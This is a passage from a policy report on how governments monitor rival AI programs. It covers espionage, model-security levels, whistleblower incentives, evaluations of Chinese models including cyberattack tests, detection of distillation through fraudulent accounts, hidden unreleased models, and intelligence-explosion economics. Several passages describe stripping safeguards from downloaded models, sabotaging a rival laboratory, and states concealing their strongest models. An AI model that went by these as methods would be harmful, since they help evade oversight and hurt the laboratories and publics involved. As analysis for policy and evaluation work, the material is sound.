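All this supports the view that open societies are easier to penetrate, but the public record exaggerates the difference. American prosecutors publish their accusations, journalists follow the trials and companies confirm breaches. China releases no comparable information, and the CIA doesn't announce its successes. There seems to be no publicly documented case of an American agent or hacker inside a Chinese AI laboratory. The deputy CIA director has said that such companies are legitimate targets, which suggests that the agency is interested.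 Former officials have complained that American agencies lag behind China's, which suggests that it has had trouble. Neither statement shows how much the United States knows.

### When watching is also stealing

The access that lets a state watch a rival's AI project usually lets it steal from the project too. An agent who can read the experiment logs learns how fast the rival is improving and which methods to copy. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project told Moscow that the bomb was coming and helped it build one. The overlap is even greater with AI, because copying a model's weights to test it also gives the state the model itself.

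Some information is much more useful for tracking a rival's progress than for copying its technology. A recording of executives discussing next year's priorities could give a foreign government warning but little technology, whereas Ding's files would have helped a competitor but provided almost no warning. A laboratory that discovers an intruder can't tell which purpose the intruder had, so it has to assume the worst.

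Security professionals described to Harris and Harris a scenario in which observation could lead to an attack. China sees that an American laboratory is close to superintelligence, steals what it needs to catch up, and then quietly sabotages the laboratory while Chinese companies finish the work. A company that takes this scenario seriously will try to keep out every foreign observer, including one whose government only wants reassurance.

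Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a rival could test a model's abilities without seeing its weights, if both governments agree. The owner would run the model inside a protected area of a chip that accepts only software both sides have approved. This would also prevent the owner from seeing confidential test material. Scher and Thiergart caution that current chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state and that tests of many important properties are still unreliable. The rival would also need proof that it was testing the owner's best model and not a weaker substitute.

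### Stronger security and poorer visibility

Better security makes an AI project harder for rivals to steal from or observe. A RAND team led by Sella Nevo has defined five levels of protection for AI models. According to a summary in AI Frontiers, they range from Level 1, which stops amateur hackers, to Level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable state organizations. Such an organization may have more than 1,000 people and spend years on one operation, combining hacking with recruited agents and tampered equipment.

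RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a design for a Level 5 site that runs finished models. The design divides the computers into strictly separate parts and connects some of them through data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the most critical components behave as intended. RAND thinks builders could start now with proven technology. Because the sites would have limited connections, fixed software and very restricted physical access, it recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response.

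Those limits would not suit a research laboratory, where people change code and try new experiments every day. Early work would probably remain more exposed than the finished model. Once the model was in a secure site, however, foreign observers might know little about what it could do or who was using it internally.

Nevo told AI Frontiers that most staff don't need direct access to the full weights of a frontier model, so the strictest rules for protecting them would apply only to small groups. Other employees would live and work much as they do now, and some would still know about budgets, deadlines and major training runs. A rival unable to steal the model might still learn roughly when it would be ready.

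A government that wanted complete secrecy would also have to control laboratory employees. The Manhattan Project isolated its scientists at Los Alamos, but AI companies compete for people who can easily find other jobs. The policy researcher Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. China's travel controls suggest that it may be more willing than the United States to impose such conditions.

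### Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers

In a 2026 catalog of ways to verify limits on AI research, Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the methods for finding covert projects. He proposes secure and anonymous channels, large payments, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He models the payments on a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties the agency collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

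That system can't transfer directly to a secret state project, because the state is unlikely to pay a penalty that informants could share. Other governments would have to fund the rewards themselves. They would also need to check each story carefully. Mulligan warns that AI makes it easier for people seeking money to invent convincing accounts with matching documents. A tip that names a specific building or shipment would be more useful than a general warning, because analysts could check it against images and records.

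Scher's proposals assume an international agreement that bans certain research, so that a whistleblower would be exposing a violation. No such agreement currently exists. Beijing would regard a Chinese engineer who told the United States about a lawful government project as a spy, and an American reward would look like an ordinary payment for espionage.

Asylum is also harder to offer than it was a year ago. Under the reported travel rules, some of the people who know the most can't take their families abroad without permission from the government they would be exposing. An anonymous channel would be more practical for them and would let them keep reporting from inside the laboratory. But it would have to withstand the AI-assisted surveillance that Mulligan describes, and if only a few people knew about the project, the information itself could identify the whistleblower.

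## Reading published research and testing released models

An intelligence service can learn a lot about a rival's AI without recruiting spies, because companies publish papers to attract staff and release models to attract customers. Many Chinese laboratories also let anyone download their models' weights, so an analyst in Washington can run the same models their developers do. This material is cheap and legal to collect, but the developer chooses what to publish and when.

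### What papers, weights and notices reveal

A technical paper may give a model's design, training method, amount of data and number of chips. An analyst can then estimate the compute behind the model with a common rule of thumb:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training data

Parameters are the model's individual weights, and active parameters are the ones it uses at each step. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

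Open weights let an analyst confirm a model's design. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its page for the model lists 896 "experts", or separate blocks of weights, of which the model selects 16 for each token. These figures help an analyst work out how much compute the model needs to run. But NVIDIA lists the size of the model's training data as undisclosed, so the formula above is missing an input.

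Job notices can show where a laboratory is expanding and what equipment it uses, for example if it wants engineers who know Huawei's chips. Patents are less useful for warning because patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, but a patent can still connect an inventor to an employer.

### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that shook stock markets, on January 20, 2025. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering. The company had already published most of the method behind R1.

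| Date | Public sign | What an analyst could have learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Profiles in the Chinese press | The company's ambitions and its large new office |
| February 2024 | Paper on a mathematics model | The reinforcement learning method DeepSeek later used for R1 |
| May 2024 | V2 model and paper | A design that made large models much cheaper to run |
| November 2024 | Public preview of R1 | Reasoning ability that anyone could test |
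| December 2024 | V3 model and technical report | The model underlying R1, and the compute used to train it |

The founder's aims were public too. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, he wanted to build AI that could learn tasks the way a human does, and he chose to work on new model designs because advanced chips were scarce in China. He hired mostly recent graduates of top Chinese universities, so an intelligence service that tracked only famous scientists might have overlooked the team.

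DeepSeek's V3 technical report contained enough detail for an analyst to check its main claim. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 trillion trillion calculations. DeepSeek reported using 2.66 million chip-hours for this training, on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. To finish in that time, each chip would have had to run at about a third of its peak speed at standard precision, which is normal.

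The company said it used 2,048 of these chips. At the roughly 1.3 kW per chip that Scher and Thiergart assume, the cluster would have drawn less than 3 MW, well below the 10 MW at which satellites reliably find data centers. The published report was therefore a far better source on this project than any satellite image.

The famous training cost came from the same document. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours, its total for all stages, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour and got $5.576 million. This covered V3 but not the further training that produced R1, and DeepSeek stated in the report that it left out earlier research and experiments. The figure was therefore not the cost of catching up with American laboratories. Despite DeepSeek's disclosure, GovCIO Media's opinion piece *The DeepSeek Saga Analyzed as a Cognitive Weapon* presents the figure as a way of manipulating perceptions,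 because the true cost includes infrastructure and staff.

The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* reports that, despite these signs, senior policymakers in the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading AI developers said they were surprised. Yet some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the fall of 2024, and the research firm SemiAnalysis had published several articles about the company. The policy researcher Tim Fist told Congress that the initial American reaction relied only on DeepSeek's own analysis of what its model could do. He wanted a government team that could evaluate foreign models quickly and predict the abilities of unreleased ones.

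AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) treats the DeepSeek episode as a warning against relying on chips and data centers to measure progress. The warning is right but incomplete, because DeepSeek had also published its algorithms, and observers mainly failed to pay attention. Most intelligence work on the subject is classified, though, so the public can't rule out that agencies wrote good warnings and their leaders ignored them.

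Hindsight makes DeepSeek look easier to spot than it was. The Cipher Brief suggests that analysts could have started from Chinese AI policy, because DeepSeek's home city of Hangzhou offers developers up to 250 million yuan a year in computing vouchers. But Hangzhou is full of technology companies, so the vouchers alone would not have singled out DeepSeek. The November preview was a much stronger clue, and it gave anyone who tested it two months' notice.

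### Testing a rival's models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now tests Chinese models soon after release. It published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025 and found that the company's models lagged behind American ones. That November, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at that point, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

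CAISI's method borrows from school examinations, where a statistician can estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The model takes the student's place:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI scores models on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In May 2026, it gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5, the best American model it tested, 1,260 (CAISI 2026). The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

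On a public mathematics test, V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The gap may be wider on the private test because public questions can end up in training data. Developers can also choose which tests to report. CAISI chose its tests in advance, which guards against selective reporting in its own evaluation.

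Three estimates of V4's lag behind American models show how much the choice of tests matters. CAISI calculated that DeepSeek's reported scores would put V4 level with American models about two months old. DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its own paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI's own tests put the lag at eight months.

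CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the agency's tests of a model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so Z.ai could not watch the tests or alter the answers. CAISI first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. Small choices still affected the results, and scores on mathematics tests were 5 to 10 percent lower without the instructions Z.ai had supplied for those questions.

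CAISI also tested American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide their abilities. A Chinese government tester could do the same with a downloaded Chinese model but would have to test Claude or GPT through an ordinary account, with the safeguards on. Its scores for American models in sensitive fields such as hacking would therefore probably be too low.

Early reactions to a release can differ greatly from test results. Four days after Kimi K3 appeared, Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported analysts' view that it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Three days later, America's CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published joint test results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Given 41 known flaws in the software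 behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never built an attack that took full control, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading models.

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported cyberattack scores of 32.2 percent for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. But the testers ran only a few cyber tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their results do not measure its scientific or mathematical ability. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

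Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did better. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found that it could build complete attacks without human help. Others reached compatible results. CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open model to date. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw it complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open model. Japan's AI safety institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

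### How far behind China is

Analysts usually express the gap in months, by asking when American models first reached the level of today's best Chinese model. The answer depends on which American model they compare it with. Suppose American models score 148 in January and 154 in May, and a Chinese model scores 150 in August. The lag is seven months if the Chinese model is matched to the January model and three if it is matched to the May model. Drawing a smooth line between the two American scores gives a lag of a little under six months. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers the smooth line because it doesn't favor either side, but warns that it can hide a sudden change in the trend.

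The main estimates also compare different things. Epoch AI compares Chinese models with American ones on an index that combines many tests, and separately compares open models with closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index that covers only hacking, while UK AISI has its own cyber tests.

| Comparison | Lag | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
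| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026), five subjects | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026), overall | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, cyber only | 4–7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026), cyber only | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |

The last row is only a rough guide to China, although the strongest open models are Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives the same four-month figure, taken from a Mozilla report. Dan Wang's November estimate of six to nine months is still the best figure for publicly released models. Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on copying among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

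It is less certain whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and cites independent measurements in which the gap stayed roughly constant, while CAISI showed it widening. UK AISI measured a lag in hacking of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and found that the lag had since narrowed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further in a joint report that November, declaring that a safe six-month lead could no longer be assumed in cybersecurity. Barry's estimate of six to seven months doesn't support a claim that strong. The committee has better reason to doubt that the lead is safe, because attackers can cheaply remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

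Percentages are a poor way to express the gap between American and Chinese models, because the difference will look small when both score close to 100 on an easy test. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports Stanford University's finding that the best American model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026. DeepSeek V4 was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 in mathematics but 34 behind on PortBench.

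Rankings also go out of date quickly. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models.

### Catching a rival copying

A company that sells access to its model over the internet keeps records of what customers ask. These records can expose distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Ordinary customers ask about many subjects at irregular times, but in a copying campaign many accounts send similar questions, concentrate on valuable skills such as coding, and often share payment details or network addresses.

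The Cipher Brief's *China's DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security* reported in early 2025 that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described other campaigns in much more detail, attributing more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

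MiniMax's campaign was the largest, and Anthropic detected it before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An intelligence service can use such traffic to learn that a rival is training a model before the model is released, and to get a fair idea of which skills the rival wants it to have.

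The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigations have found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts in this way. It concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Usage records alone can't establish that, because they show how many questions a rival asked but not how much its model improved. The records would also miss a secret project that was already ahead, since it would have little reason to copy anyone.

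Chinese developers get less information of this kind about Americans. When a user downloads an open model and runs it privately, the developer has no record of the user's questions.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Tests of released models give only a lower bound on a country's AI ability, as CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 illustrate. Anthropic had given its Mythos Preview model only to selected cyber defenders because of its hacking ability. Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on the browser-flaw test, while the better of the two generally available American models that CAISI tested scored 41 percent. A foreign intelligence service without access to Mythos Preview would have underestimated American ability by a wide margin.

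Mathematical results published in the autumn of 2026 provided more evidence. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of an error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). On December 2, Anthropic published a proof by an internal model that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes the result.

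A proof is unusually good evidence of a hidden model's ability, because a foreign mathematician can check it without ever using the model. The proof doesn't show how much compute the model needed or how often it failed. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it made progress on roughly 9 percent. Outsiders have to rely on the company for that total. Both companies chose to publish, but a government that wanted to hide such a model could keep its proofs secret.

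Unreleased models also affect the estimated gap between countries:

Gap between internal models = public gap + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release

As an illustration, if the public gap is seven months, and American companies hold models back for four months and Chinese companies for one, the real gap is ten months. If Chinese companies hold models back for eight months instead, the real gap is only three. Washington can ask American companies about their delays, but it would need human or cyber sources to learn how long a Chinese laboratory has been using a model privately.

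AI Frontiers warns that China might spread false information to make its AI progress look slower and so avoid sabotage. A state could also hide its progress by releasing a weaker model and keeping its best one secret, and no test of the released model would reveal this. But companies competing for customers have an incentive to make their models look better, which is one reason to treat their published scores as optimistic.

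### When a laboratory goes quiet

A halt in publishing can be a sign of secret work, and the best-known case is from nuclear physics. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. He was right, although Soviet spies in Britain had already reported the project.

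Flyorov's inference was strong because a whole field had stopped publishing at once, during a war, and its scientists had no commercial reason to do so. AI companies have commercial reasons to withhold work, since they may want to protect a profitable method or charge for a model they used to give away. Safety work can also delay a release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A foreign analyst who saw only the delay could have suspected a more worrying reason.

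It is also hard to interpret a researcher's disappearance from public view. They may have changed jobs or, in China, failed to get permission to travel. The sign is stronger when several specialists in one subject stop publishing at the same time while their employer continues to hire and buy chips. Even then, it suggests only that they are working on something their employer wants to protect, not what it is or how far along they are. To notice the change, an analyst needs records of who was publishing beforehand. This favors American observers for now, because Chinese laboratories have published more about their methods than leading American ones, which already disclose little.

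That advantage may not last. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. A restriction would be weak evidence of a secret project, since Beijing could want to protect its companies' technology. But CAISI could no longer download the best Chinese models, and American estimates of the gap would increasingly depend on models that China had already surpassed.

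## Why better algorithms and AI-run research can go unseen

A laboratory can train much better AI without adding a single chip if its researchers find ways to get more out of the chips it has. Satellite images and sales records show only physical compute. What a laboratory can do with that depends on its effective compute:

Effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a site holds 100,000 H100e, and over a year its owner's methods become three times as efficient. The site can now do work that would have taken 300,000 H100e with the old methods. It looks the same from orbit, its electricity use hasn't changed, and every chip is still at the location listed in the sales records. An analyst who counted only hardware would report no change.

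### How fast efficiency is rising

Researchers estimate the growth of algorithmic efficiency from how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. For example, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.6-fold a year.

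Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates two to six times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about three, based on the falling price of open models after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates only 1.6, but leaves out gains from changing the amount of data or the size of the model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, estimates 16 to 60. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is ten times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50.

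These rates would have very different effects on the site with 100,000 H100e:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 160,000 H100e | 256,000 H100e |
| 3 times | 300,000 H100e | 900,000 H100e |
| 10 times | 1 million H100e | 10 million H100e |
| 60 times | 6 million H100e | 360 million H100e |

The estimates differ partly because public figures for training compute have been scarce since 2024, so some depend on a handful of models. Ho illustrates how misleading this can be with GPT-5, which came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain happened every month, efficiency would rise 244 million-fold in a year.

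MIRI's figure also describes catching up to a level of capability already reached. A follower can train cheaply on the answers of a stronger model, which the leader doesn't have. The highest rates may therefore be suitable for tracking a state that is behind, but they probably overstate progress at the frontier.

The evidence supports growth of "several times a year" much better than it supports any single number. Even so, a hardware count goes out of date quickly. After two years, a site's effective compute would be 11 times higher with tenfold annual growth than with annual tripling. That gap is far larger than the usual error in estimating a data center's power from its cooling equipment.

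Better data may account for much of the gain, according to Ho, and purchases of data can be traced. Laboratories pay outside firms for expert-written problems and practice tasks, and one such firm, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. An intelligence service could look for those payments or recruit the contractors, but it would learn less this way if the laboratory's own models generated the data.

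### How much compute a discovery needs

Many important advances have needed only a small group of chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the hardware behind each from the original papers. About half needed less computing power than eight H100s, which draw around 10 kW. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, came from experiments on one machine, whose eight older chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100.

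Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no total computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be tested without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across a large cluster, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

The amount of hardware used to develop a typical algorithmic innovation has roughly doubled each year, and Barnett projects that it will reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A cluster of that size would draw about 1.3 MW, still well below the 10 MW at which satellites reliably find data centers.

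Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, much of the later testing at larger scale, and everything closed laboratories kept private, so they understate the research effort behind these innovations. But a team with few chips could probably use them more carefully than these researchers did.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that important advances need more compute. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, and compared the compute each needed to reach the same accuracy. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

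Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023. They estimated that the switch to transformers had made training 352 times as efficient, and that a better balance between model size and data had added a factor of 3.7. Both gains depend on scale. The remaining innovations they considered added only a factor of 2.6:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. A change of this kind may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small test, so a team that avoids large, more visible tests could discard it.

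This result depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest LSTM experiments used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a 2023 training run, and the study doesn't cover reinforcement learning or anything invented after 2023.

The transformer is important evidence in both studies. Its inventors used very little hardware, yet it accounts for most of the later gain. They also didn't need a giant cluster to see that it was good, since Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a modern transformer would have been about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM even at 2017 budgets. A hidden team could therefore make a major discovery and recognize its value without being noticed, but it would need large runs to learn how well the idea scaled and to turn it into a dangerous model.

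The need for large tests is an obstacle for a covert project with only a few small clusters. It is much less of an obstacle for a company with a known site of 100,000 H100e, where a large test would look like another routine experiment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

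### When AI systems do the research

Software-only acceleration is fast progress that comes from AI systems improving AI methods, with little or no new hardware. Human researchers take years to train, but an AI researcher is a program running on chips. If it finds a way to run itself on half the compute, the laboratory can run twice as many copies on the chips it already has, and those copies can look for the next improvement. If this process speeds up by itself, it is called an intelligence explosion.

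Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which slows the process down. To see which effect wins, let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The acceleration sustains itself only if r is greater than 1. In a simple model where AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers rises in step with efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes longer or shorter than the last according to this formula:

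Time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^((1 − r) ÷ r)

If r is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months. If r is 0.5, they take 24 and 48 months, so progress slows.

AI systems that do research also have to become more capable, not just cheaper. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to models that assume enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, since no number of first-year students could do the work of a leading AI scientist. In Tadepalli's model, cheaper AI alone eventually fails because people still have to do the remaining tasks, while more capable AI alone fails because the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

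Tadepalli calculates a separate version of r for each kind of progress, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. The estimate is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. It never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurs in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The yearly rate of efficiency growth, on which estimates differ widely, is therefore the most useful number an intelligence service could obtain.

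Cunningham and colleagues reach a somewhat more skeptical answer with a different test. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests into one score. The acceleration sustains itself if:

return to research × research gain per index point × 6.5 > 1

The index rises 6.5 points when effective compute grows about 2.7-fold. The calculation uses a return to research of 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. With these values, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

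To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models that were released more than a year apart and scored 16 points apart on the index. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. If that whole increase came over those 16 points, productivity rose about 9 percent per point. Reaching 15 percent per point would have taken a ninefold increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, though the feedback was getting stronger.

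That conclusion depends on the same uncertain growth rate. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1. The threshold then falls to about 7 percent per point, which Anthropic's figure would already exceed.

### Whether experiments run short of compute

Skeptics of an intelligence explosion argue that AI researchers would soon run out of computers for their experiments. Nobody can tell by thought alone which training method works best, so a million AI researchers would have to share the same chips. Economists can describe the problem with a standard formula for combining two inputs, here setting today's compute and research labor at 1 and giving them equal weight:

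Research speed = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × researchers^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ)

The number ρ measures how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute. If ρ is below zero, adding researchers cannot speed up research beyond a fixed limit.

| Value of ρ | Maximum research speed with today's compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | About 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | About 1,000 times |
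| 0 | No ceiling |

Studies of the wider economy put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which would limit research to between 2 and 100 times its present speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that these studies are a poor guide because they mostly compare factories whose ratio of workers to machines differs by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would increase research labor many thousandfold. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers rather than smarter ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed that progress would be six times as fast if everyone in a laboratory were as good as its best employee.

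Forethought's most interesting reply is that even if compute is fixed, the number of experiments isn't. When methods become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. A skeptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and those still need as much compute as before. But the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, and progress hasn't obviously slowed. Forethought concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that compute shortages slow progress only in the later stages.

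Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the choices of four laboratories between 2014 and 2024 to test whether compute and researchers can replace each other. The result depended on how they measured compute. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the laboratories bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that the two can readily replace each other. But frontier models were growing so fast that the cost of one full-size experiment rose more quickly than salaries. When Whitfill and Wu counted those experiments instead of raw compute, they found that extra researchers were almost useless without more experiments.

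The study can't settle which version is right, because it has only 27 observations and assumes that research compute was always a third of training compute. That assumption looks doubtful given the estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024, although the two figures may not define research in the same way.

Work from 2026 has added other possible bottlenecks. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho points out that if past gains came from training ever larger models with a few good ideas, earlier studies overestimated how much research effort contributed. In a July report summarized in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell warns that millions of AI researchers may be hard to coordinate, because someone has to divide up their work and combine the results. Tadepalli's simulations leave out shortages of compute for experiments and training,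 which probably makes their 49 percent figure too high.

The two sides' estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year on existing hardware. Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, still puts the chance of a similar outcome at about 15 percent. A smaller acceleration could also be dangerous. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, think an explosion would probably produce more than three years of progress in less than one.

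A compute shortage would help an observer, because the laboratory would have to buy more chips or divert chips from serving customers, and either could leave a trace. Without a shortage, the most dangerous project might have the least need to buy anything.

### How far AI-run research had come by late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI was speeding up research at the leading American laboratories, but people were still an important part of it. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues collect much of it. Besides the fourfold gain its engineers estimated, Anthropic reported that each engineer was adding about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers, its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April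 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. This is probably the most useful figure for a foreign analyst, because it describes a large change in how a laboratory used its chips that outsiders could not have seen. A covert project would not have announced such a change.

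Each of these measures has problems. Counting lines of code rewards longer programs, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 study, experienced programmers were slower with AI than without it. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. But Epoch AI found a similar trend in the code for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The share of working days on which a contributor's code represented a very large amount of work rose from about 2 percent to about 8 percent in a year.

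The models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better, but often failed at complicated debugging. In May 2026, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028.

Even researchers on good terms with the laboratories lack the numbers they need most. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their efficiency is growing, how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. An intelligence service would want the same figures and would usually have to steal them.

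### Traces that could remain

AI-run research might still change how a company treats its customers, its staff and its secrets. All of these changes have innocent explanations too.

| Trace | Innocent explanation | What would make it more suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Customers face tighter limits, higher prices or canceled products while the company adds chips | Demand is growing faster than supply, or an ordinary training run has started | The limits last for months although customer numbers are flat |
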